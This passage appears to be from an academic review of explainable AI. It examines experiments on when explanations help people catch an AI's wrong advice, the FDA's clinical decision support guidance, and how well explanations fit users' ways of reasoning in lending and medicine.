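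Across 1,440 such decisions, teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. This was better than the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the right AI teammate whenever at least one was right. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. In one case, one AI teammate agreed with the team with 95% confidence, while the other disagreed with 80% confidence but cited the text of the question. The team trusted this citation more, switched, and was right.

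The explanations were not randomly assigned, so AI systems that cite clues may also be better at answering, or may cite them mostly on easier questions. Explanations also seem to have played a small part in the teams' success. One researcher watched recordings of the tournaments and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams mentioned agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and explanations in 4.4%.

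Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that predicted a right answer with those that predicted whether a team would choose the answer. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently were good predictors of a right answer. Teams gave more weight to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. The only leading feature on both lists was whether the explanation relied on evidence from the question. Quotations are easy to add to a wrong answer, so a designer who added them only because users like them could make the explanations more persuasive without making them more informative.

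The players got better at judging their AI teammates. When the two disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They had watched the same systems succeed and fail over several rounds, which fits the idea that people need to learn how an AI performs. We can't tell from the tournaments how much the explanations contributed.

A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It used questions from the law-school admission test and had 80 participants. As with the puzzles, each participant saw ten AI answers, six of them right. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw its probability, an explanation by a human expert taken from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, or an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

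Participants were right 48.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.0% with probabilities, 55.5% with the experts' explanations and 72.5% with ChatGPT's explanations. Only the last group did better than the AI, which was right on 60% of the questions. The next table compares this experiment with the car-price experiment. Each pair of figures shows the result without explanations, then with them.

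| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, car prices | Language model | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school questions | Human expert | 62.5% → 68.3% | 27.5% → 36.2% |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school questions | Language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

An explanation that only persuades should raise the first rate and lower the second, roughly as happened with the car prices. Both rates rose with the law-school questions, so these participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, possibly because the questions were short arguments and participants could check each step of an explanation against the text. A car buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price has no such text to check the claim against. In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues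 also found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check.

The law-school result still needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, which looks like a copying error. Even the most successful group corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes. In the visual puzzles, the same type of explanation, fluent text written by a language model, was associated with the lowest rate of correction. Knowing that an AI explains its recommendations in prose is therefore not enough to predict whether the explanations will help.

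### Right advice with a wrong explanation

The experiments so far mostly concern people who accept wrong advice. An AI can also give right advice for a wrong reason. A user who follows it makes a good decision but may learn something false. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 participants who had to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, styles that beginners easily confuse.

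Participants first classified six buildings alone, then were split into four groups to classify 12 more. One group had no help, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw the answer with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answers were always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but described them in terms of a different style. Participants could notice the contradiction by opening a page that described all three styles. At the end, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

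| | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the AI was always right, the first column also shows how often participants with an AI accepted its answer. Those given incorrect explanations rejected it 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those given correct explanations. The group with incorrect explanations still usually followed the answer, even though the explanation did not fit it, and did about as well as people who saw no explanation. They also reported nearly as much trust in the AI as participants given correct explanations, and slightly more than those who saw only the answer.

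The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that incorrect explanations would make people worse at the task afterwards, but the results did not support this. Participants who had read incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were about as accurate as people who had seen only the answers, and about 11 points better than they had been at the start. Seeing 12 right answers apparently taught them something about the styles, even though the explanations were incorrect.

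The harm showed up more clearly in what participants believed about the styles. Participants who had read incorrect explanations scored about 8 points lower when describing the styles in their own words than those who had seen only the answers. Of the three differences the researchers tested, only this one was significant. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed reasonably well with those of two human coders. Some participants may therefore have learned to recognise a building's style while giving the wrong reasons for it. Spitzer and colleagues call their result a "misinformation effect", a term from psychology for the way false information received after an event can distort people's memory of it. However, they tested what people had learned, not how they remembered an event.

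A loan officer could pick up false beliefs in the same way. If an AI correctly recommends declining an application but wrongly gives the lack of a co-applicant as the reason, the bank loses nothing on that case, but the officer may start to distrust people who apply alone. This false belief would not show up in records of her accuracy with the AI, only once she had to decide without the AI.

Beginners are probably at greater risk than experts because they have less knowledge to help them spot a bad reason. In a 2024 bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues had 136 participants of varying expertise identify birds, and compared written explanations with ones that showed similar images. Incorrect explanations affected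 both participants' reliance on the AI and their accuracy when working with it. The effect of each format also depended on whether a participant tended to think in words or in pictures.

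## Choosing explanations that make an answer easier to check

The explanations that helped people with law-school questions and the ones that failed with car prices were both fluent text from a language model. To account for such mixed results, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the recommendation is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much work as solving the task alone.

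### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Suppose someone has to colour the dots of a large network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. Finding a solution may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each connection. Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the finished colouring, because it lets the user check the AI's answer without repeating the long search.

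Many explanations don't make an answer easier to check. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people judged the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the answer, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether the explanation in each allowed users to verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the 24 where it did not, they failed to do so. In the other three they succeeded, but they also succeeded without explanations, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

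The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations users could verify after they knew the results. They classed the experts' explanations of law-school questions as unverifiable, but in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations of such questions helped people correct the AI. How easily a user can check an answer may therefore depend on how the explanation is written, as well as on the task.

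### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, not as an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. Users weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. The following inequality is a simplified illustration of that choice, not a formula from their paper. Checking pays when:

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the check catches it) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking

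Suppose the loan officer's AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 75% of its errors, and each error she misses takes her ten minutes to fix. Checking a recommendation then saves her an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.5 minutes of rework, so it is worth doing only if the check takes less time than that.

If the bank buys a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the gain falls to 0.375 minutes, or about 22 seconds. The one-minute check now takes longer than it saves, so the officer may stop checking and miss the remaining errors. A more accurate AI therefore needs explanations that are quicker to check.

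An error may also matter more to the bank than to the officer. If a bad loan is as bad for the bank as losing 100 minutes, the bank would want her to make the two-minute check that she has good reason to skip.

The inequality leaves out the possibility that a check will lead her to reject good advice. It also assumes she knows the numbers, which in practice she would have to guess.

### Five experiments with mazes

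Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits they could reach from the start. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

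The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, 340 participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with the highlighted path. Those who saw the path accepted wrong advice less often on hard mazes, but there was no clear difference on easy and medium ones.

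**Explanation format.** In the second experiment, 170 new participants saw the route in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. On medium and hard mazes, they accepted wrong advice more often than participants in the first experiment who had seen the highlighted path. They did no better than people who had seen no explanation.

The two formats describe the same route. To check the path, a participant looks along it for a place where it crosses a wall. To check the directions, she has to read each word, find the next square, see whether a wall is in the way and then find her place in the text again. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes checking the directions as being as complex as solving the maze. The directions contained everything a participant needed to find the error, but few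 participants seem to have thought checking them was worth the effort.

**More obvious errors.** The third experiment added 31 participants, all with hard mazes. For 16 of them, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued in blue beyond the wall, and none of them accepted any wrong advice. Fifteen people are too few to show that such a design always works. Also, software that can turn the path blue has already found the error, so a real system could withdraw the recommendation instead. The design makes more sense when a separate program checks the explanation, for example by comparing a quoted income with the payslip on file.

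In the fourth experiment, 114 participants worked on hard mazes and earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted wrong advice less often when they could earn more. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, which is valuable confirmation because the second and third experiments had reused participants from earlier groups.

The next table gives the main estimates. A positive number means people accepted wrong advice more often under the first condition. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A range that excludes zero indicates a clear difference.

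| Comparison | Mazes | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation or highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation or highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation or highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions or highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions or highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
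| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| No explanation or highlighted path (fourth experiment) | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the path made no difference on easy mazes. Their data don't clearly establish this, because the range of estimated effects for easy mazes includes the effect they found on hard ones. The evidence that the path helps on hard mazes is much firmer.

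The fifth experiment measured how much pay 76 participants would give up for an explanation. They could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or also get an explanation and earn less, starting at 50 credits. The offer for using the explanation rose each time a participant declined it and fell each time they accepted it. After five choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the participant had no preference between the two options.

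Participants valued the highlighted path about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than they valued written directions. On a medium maze, 19 credits were worth roughly two cents. The sums are tiny, but participants placed the highest value on the kind of explanation that had reduced overreliance in the other experiments.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas real systems can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks flawless. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun with a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the explanation highlighted the answer. They stopped that study early because the effect did not appear to be large. Of the 74 participants who read the longer texts without highlights, at least 24 wrote that they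 had skimmed or searched for the answer, so the task was probably too easy for highlights to save much work. This interpretation fits the theory, but the researchers reached it after seeing the result.

### What users can check

Two explanations in the same format can differ in how well they help people check an answer. Fok and Weld compare two that both highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, so a user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may show accurately why the AI made its mistake, yet a user has to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

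A heat map over an X-ray has the same weakness, because a doctor still has to decide whether the shadow in a marked area is a tumour. The map can occasionally expose a serious fault. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the map highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But a diagnosis can be wrong even when the map highlights the right area, or right even when the model relied on an irrelevant mark. In the second case, a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the map makes a mistake she might have avoided without it.

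| Explanation | What the user can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a maze | Whether it crosses a wall | If it does, which exit is right |
| Quoted passage | Whether it supports the answer | Whether the source is reliable and complete |
| Step in a proof | Whether it follows from earlier steps | Whether the starting assumptions are true |
| Heat map over an X-ray | Whether the model relied on an irrelevant area | Whether the marked area shows disease |

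Some checks can only confirm an answer, and others can only cast doubt on it. In a maze, a valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because another route might exist. A user who is shown a path through a wall still has to solve the maze herself, so the explanation helps her avoid an error but doesn't save her any time.

An explanation also has to address the question the user is trying to answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the user must find the nearest. They predict that showing only a path to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the user couldn't tell whether the other two were closer. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let her compare them. Fok and Weld don't test this prediction in their paper, but the same reasoning applies to a bank officer who has to choose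 the cheapest of three repayment plans. She needs the cost of all three rather than a detailed breakdown of one.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld think being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. A person who guesses the right exit from a maze and then draws a valid path to it hasn't faithfully explained how she chose the exit, but the path still proves her right. This view is reasonable for one maze, but in the earlier example, where the explanation made a true remark about repayments and hid the role of the postcode, the officer could reach a correct decision while the bank kept using a model that may discriminate against other applicants.

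### Decisions that are hard in a different way

Highlighting the path through a maze helped most when the task was hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. All participants saw the AI's answer, and 97 also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured word highlights.

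The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged the same biographies without AI:

Difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

With five options, at least 20% of people must choose the most common answer. The difficulty is 1 if only 20% choose it, 0.5 if 60% do, and 0 if everyone does. The score measures how divided people are, so a biography that everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy.

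The team analysed 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. On the easiest ones, participants who saw highlights accepted the wrong answer less often than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared on the hardest biographies, where the highlights may have done harm.

Hard mazes and hard biographies are difficult for different reasons. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one correct exit, and anyone can recognise a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one occupation fits it. If the AI answers "surgeon" and highlights "patients", a reader who already sees that the person is a psychologist can dismiss the highlight, but it doesn't help a reader who is trying to choose between surgeon and physician.

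The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The change in the highlights' effect on agreement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the corresponding change for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). The researchers had also predicted a different pattern, in which highlights would have no effect on easy decisions and would increase overreliance on hard ones. The evidence would be more convincing if a second experiment found the observed pattern after researchers had predicted it.

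If the result holds, it limits where highlighted words are worth showing. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them when people supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. For difficult decisions, they recommend giving users information about the subject itself. They mention a system that cites medical literature with its recommendations, because clinicians also use the literature to check colleagues' suggestions.

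### Answers that nobody can check in time

Fok and Weld largely accept the objection that the theory works for puzzles but not for the most important decisions, which have no answer to check. They give loan applications as an example of a task that may have no demonstrably correct answer when someone has to decide. Two applicants could have identical files and receive the same recommendation, but one could repay and the other default, and no explanation could have helped the loan officer predict which one would repay.

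She can still check some of the reasons for the recommendation, such as a claim that existing repayments exceed the policy limit. But she can't confirm the forecast that the applicant will probably default until it is too late. A designer can show the forecast separately from the claims she can check. Otherwise, after confirming every figure on the screen, she may feel that she has confirmed the forecast too.

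For the forecast, Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the user followed a good strategy rather than by how the case turned out. The officer relies on the AI appropriately if she follows it when she can expect it to do better than she would. They compare this to photographers who usually leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. To know when to follow the model, the officer would need a record of how often it has been right, preferably for similar applicants, and an explanation of the individual case would add little.

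Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians asked for something similar. They had no time to study feature attributions for individual patients and wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

### The US rule for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software's makers intend it to let health care professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

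FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this legally non-binding guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. Software that meets only the fourth criterion is still a device. For example, software that analyses X-rays or other medical images fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however well it explains its findings.

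For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant patient information and point out what is unknown. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), adds that the software should put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

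These recommendations cover facts about the case and evidence about the tool, the two kinds of help discussed above. But they include no specific request for developers to show that professionals catch the tool's wrong advice. The written maze directions gave the whole route in plain language, yet participants who read them accepted as much wrong advice as people who saw no explanation.

The FDA also considers whether professionals have time for a review. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for this software. The same software fails the fourth criterion if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, as does an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA reasons that people depend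 more on automated suggestions when they must act urgently, because they cannot properly consider anything else.

Until 2026, the FDA treated urgency as part of the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved urgency to the fourth criterion but still did not define when a decision is time-critical. The 24-hour example gives little guidance to a developer whose software supports decisions doctors make over several days.

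## Matching explanations to the way users reason

The FDA recommends that developers describe their software in plain language, but an accurate, clearly worded explanation can still call for an inference that the user doesn't normally make. A mode of reasoning is the kind of inference someone uses to reach or check a judgement, such as applying a cut-off, adding up weighted factors or comparing a case with earlier ones. A user who reasons in one mode and receives an explanation in another has to translate it into her own terms, learn the new mode, or ignore the explanation.

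Users can face this burden even when they have the relevant knowledge. The loan officer may know what a debt ratio is and what the bank's policy requires, yet have no practice in deciding how far a long employment history makes up for high debts. Similarly, a writer who judges sentences by ear may know the rule a grammar checker cites but have no practice in reasoning from it.

### One loan explained in three ways

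Suppose the officer rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. An applicant has debts at 45%, a long record in the same job and some savings. She would decline without looking at the job or the savings. The AI recommends approval, because its model adds up factors and approves any application that scores above 0.50:

0.50 (start) − 0.15 (debts at 45%) + 0.20 (long job) + 0.05 (savings) = 0.60

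This is a feature attribution, and additive attributions in general have the form:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is a starting value (often the model's average output), and each other term is one input's contribution to the output.

The officer can check the sum in her head and the facts against the documents, but she still won't know whether to approve. Under her own rule, nothing can compensate for debts above the limit, so she now has to decide whether anything should. If so, she also has to judge whether long employment should count a third more in the applicant's favor than the debts count against them (0.20 versus 0.15), and whether a margin of 0.10 is comfortable.

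She could translate the chart by removing one factor at a time. Without the savings, the score is 0.55 and the model still approves, but without the long job it is 0.40 and the model declines. The approval therefore depends on the job, and she probably has a view on whether to make an exception for someone with a secure job. But she would have to do the arithmetic herself to find that question, and the maze experiments suggest that few people do such work when they can skip it. She could also learn to think in points, given enough cases with known outcomes. Or she could ignore the chart and apply her 40% limit as before, or accept the total without asking where it came from.

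A *counterfactual* explanation of the same case would name the smallest change that reverses the decision. In symbols, it is the altered application x* that solves:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ for which decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

The function d measures how far apart two applications are. If the model deducts 0.01 for every percentage point of debt above 30% of income, the applicant's deduction is 0.15 at 45%. At 55%, the deduction would be 0.25 and the total would fall to 0.50, which is no longer above the cut-off. The screen could therefore show the officer the message "If debts were 55% of income instead of 45%, the model would recommend declining."

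This is much closer to her own way of thinking, because it gives her a limit to compare with the bank's. But the limit belongs to this applicant alone. If a short job adds nothing to the score, the model's limits are as follows:

| Applicant | Score before debts | Model declines when debts reach | Officer declines when debts exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long job, savings | 0.75 | 55% | 40% |
| Long job, no savings | 0.70 | 50% | 40% |
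| Short job, savings | 0.55 | 35% | 40% |
| Short job, no savings | 0.50 | Any level | 40% |

An officer who remembers 55% as the model's general limit will be wrong about most applicants. Losing the long-held job would also reverse the decision, and the definition leaves the designer to decide whether that is a bigger or smaller change than ten more points of debt. The software that Cau and Spano used for their loan experiment deliberately varies which inputs change, so its three counterfactuals showed participants several ways to reach the opposite decision, not only the one with the smallest change.

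An *example-based* explanation might show three earlier applicants who had been in their jobs a long time and had debts of 43% to 47%, two of whom repaid. This may suit an officer who thinks back to old files. She then has to judge whether the three resemble the applicant in the ways that matter, and how much three cases can prove. But a bank that has always enforced its 40% limit would have no repayment records for such applicants, only the model's predictions.

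For this small model, the table of limits might be the best explanation. It describes the model correctly, in terms the officer already uses, and shows where she disagrees with it. But it works because only two factors besides debt matter. The model in Cau and Spano's experiment used eleven inputs. Even if ten of them had only two possible values each, a complete table of limits for the eleventh would need 1,024 rows.

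Sometimes the explanation method creates the mismatch. Cau and Spano's model was a random forest that combined the results of 100 decision trees, each of which sorted applications through a series of cut-offs. The bar chart that some participants saw presented the result as a sum of contributions instead. An officer who thinks in cut-offs could therefore get an explanation that doesn't match their reasoning, even though the model also uses cut-offs.

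### Limits in people, weighted sums in models

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should learn to build AI that reasons as its users do. What they call cognitive alignment requires the AI to reason as the user would with enough time and information, and to report that reasoning faithfully. A bank that adopted this idea would have to replace its model as well as its chart. If the screen cited the officer's 40% limit while the model still worked by adding points, the explanation would be familiar to the officer but false. This danger is greater when a language model writes the reasons.

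Keswani and colleagues' argument is partly about whether people are willing to delegate decisions to an AI. In one of their examples, a hospital requires a physician to let an AI choose which dying patient receives a kidney. One AI decides as she would when calm and rested, while the other makes similar decisions by a mechanism that she understands but finds foreign. They expect many people in her position to want the AI that thinks like them, and some to refuse to delegate such a decision to anything else. They expect people to care little about human-like reasoning in weather forecasts or debugging, and they don't claim that it is always better.

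The other part concerns understanding. Psychologists have found that people interpret another person's thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting their own perspective aside takes effort. Keswani and colleagues infer that people will find an explanation easier to follow when it uses reasoning they know. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this inference directly, which leaves a large gap in the case for changing explanations, though not in the case about willingness.

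Keswani and colleagues' evidence that models and people reason differently concerns systems that learn from human choices. Researchers typically show people pairs of options, record which one they choose, and fit a linear model, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. Keswani and colleagues object that several such projects never tested whether people decide this way. Many of the people they interviewed for a 2025 study used rules with thresholds, which a linear model can't represent.

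A model can predict a person's decisions well even if it reaches them in a different way. Suppose a bank trains a weighted sum on the officer's past decisions, and nearly all the applicants with debts above 40% also had short jobs and no savings. The model's output will match her decision on almost every file. The difference will show only when someone with high debts and an otherwise excellent record applies.

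Interviews can mislead because people may not decide as they say they do. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI could follow what she says she values or how she actually chooses. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her the conflict and asking which she wants. Some people also don't know at first how they want to decide. A designer who wants to match a user's reasoning therefore has to decide which version of it to match.

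The match may not have to be exact. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who must weigh the risk to themselves when treating the wounded. The medics would let a colleague with a somewhat different tolerance for risk decide for them. But medics who disregard group membership often refused to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group. A loan officer might likewise accept a limit of 42% but not a model that counts the applicant's postcode.

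*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) describes a similar gap in medicine and proposes an audit to detect it. Clinicians treat certain symptoms as critical, meaning that their presence is enough to diagnose a disease. A model may reach the same diagnosis from other features. For each patient with the critical symptom, a missed diagnosis counts as an ordinary error. If the model does diagnose the disease, the audit checks whether some set of other features would have guaranteed that diagnosis without the symptom. If so, the model was right but did not depend on the symptom as a clinician would.

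The loan model fails this audit because it can reach the officer's decision for a different reason. If an applicant has debts at 45%, a short time in their job and no savings, the officer declines because of the debts. The model also declines, but it would do so at any level of debt, because the other facts leave the score at 0.50. The standard is strict, though. Sonna and Grastien require the model to rely on the critical symptom alone, so a model fails if a patient has two independent grounds for the diagnosis, each sufficient on its own. Many doctors would presumably find the second ground reassuring.

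### What people say they prefer

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary kinds of AI. *Process-Hidden AI* could not accurately report how it reached its output. *Machine-Reasoning AI* reported its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign to human ways of thinking". *Human-Reasoning AI* also reported its reasoning accurately, and its makers designed it to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

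The survey asked participants to assume that all three systems were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 86.6% could imagine a scenario where they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. Participants then chose between the systems for 16 uses, and a statistically significant majority preferred Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail eligibility and military targeting. The 16 uses also included deciding whether the participant qualifies for a loan or mortgage, but Keswani and colleagues don't name this among the five. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud.

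The figure of 86.6% is weaker support than it sounds, because participants had only to imagine one scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI over either of the others. Someone who only wanted an explanation could truthfully answer yes. Some of the scenarios participants described suggest this happened. For example, one person wanted to know the process behind the conclusion, which Machine-Reasoning AI would also have supplied.

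The survey also described the two systems unevenly, one as reasoning in a foreign way and the other as reasoning like a thoughtful and informed person, so participants may have been choosing good reasoning over strange reasoning. A fairer survey would describe both as careful, or mention that human reasoning includes shortcuts and prejudices. The second description also refers to people in general, whereas the argument is about an AI that reasons like its particular user. An officer with a strict debt limit may find a thoughtful colleague's reasoning unlike her own.

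Later questions, about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents and the allocation of kidneys, were closer to the argument. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. Participants also ranked six systems, and they put a human-like AI that was easy to understand but impossible to modify above a machine-like AI that was easy to understand and modifiable. Since both systems were easy to understand, this is the survey's best evidence that people value similarity for its own sake. But the survey described the machine-like system's reasoning as very different from what the participant would want to use, so ranking it lower may have been little more than agreeing with the description.

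Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust when the stakes were low and when they were high. High stakes raised all five ratings, including those for a clear explanation (by 0.80 points) and accuracy (by 0.65). The rating for deciding as the participant would rose least, by 0.37.

These answers are all stated preferences; participants did not use an AI or have the chance to catch its errors. Assuming equal accuracy helps isolate a preference, but a hospital or bank choosing between real systems would have to find out which is more accurate, and might well prefer one with unfamiliar reasoning if it made fewer mistakes. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but argue that human-like reasoning need not reduce it and that early attempts have not always done so.

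### What doctors ask for and how they rate it

Clinicians have established habits of reasoning, so studies of them should be a better guide than a survey of the public. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed an AI that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one or two years old. They watch how the child moves, and one described the judgement as a gut feeling.

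The team first tried to use established XAI methods to explain which patterns the model had found, but this did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better. The clinicians were willing to trust the predictions once they could examine them and compare them with their own assessments. Sporsem and colleagues connect this to "evaluative AI", computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that software should present evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one and defending it.

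This result makes sense if the clinicians judge by overall impression. To use a list of weighted body movements, they would have had to break down a judgement that they make as a whole, whereas they could compare a risk estimate directly with their own.

The case is too small to show that the comparison improved clinicians' decisions. Three clinicians tested the AI on nine infants. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would on average include only about one who does. The team was also allowed to show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The clinicians could see whether the predictions matched their own judgement, but the predictions could not change their decisions for better or worse.

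Other studies that Keswani and colleagues review had similar findings. Physicians wanted explanations to use the language of their practice and to refer to familiar evidence, such as test results and medical literature. Dermatologists trusted an AI for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. But overlap may increase trust simply because people like to see their own reasons repeated, and earlier experiments found that trust only weakly predicts whether someone accepts the right advice.

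Doctors don't always prefer explanations that resemble their own. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet et al., 2025), eight German physicians read ten reports of real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. They diagnosed each patient with an epileptic seizure, fainting or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. For each patient, they explained their diagnosis in their own words and then rated three explanations generated from the output of XAI methods.

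An attribution listed two features that supported the diagnosis. A counterfactual described features that would have pointed to each of the other diagnoses. An explanation by exclusion, which Liedeker and colleagues had designed to resemble the way doctors work, gave reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses. In their own explanations, the physicians most often described the patient as a typical case. Ruling out alternatives was second most common, and listing symptoms, the pattern closest to an attribution, was third. Yet the physicians rated the attributions highest for comprehensibility and plausibility, well above the explanations by exclusion.

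This counts against a simple rule that designers should copy the form of an expert's reasoning. However, the length of the explanations could also explain the result. The attribution was one sentence with two features, while the counterfactual and the exclusion each needed two sentences and up to four features. The physicians also said in interviews that explanations should vary with the difficulty of the case. An expert may rule out alternatives when they are real possibilities but find it tedious when software does so every time. For eight of the ten patients, every physician reached the correct diagnosis alone, so they had little need for help with most of the cases.

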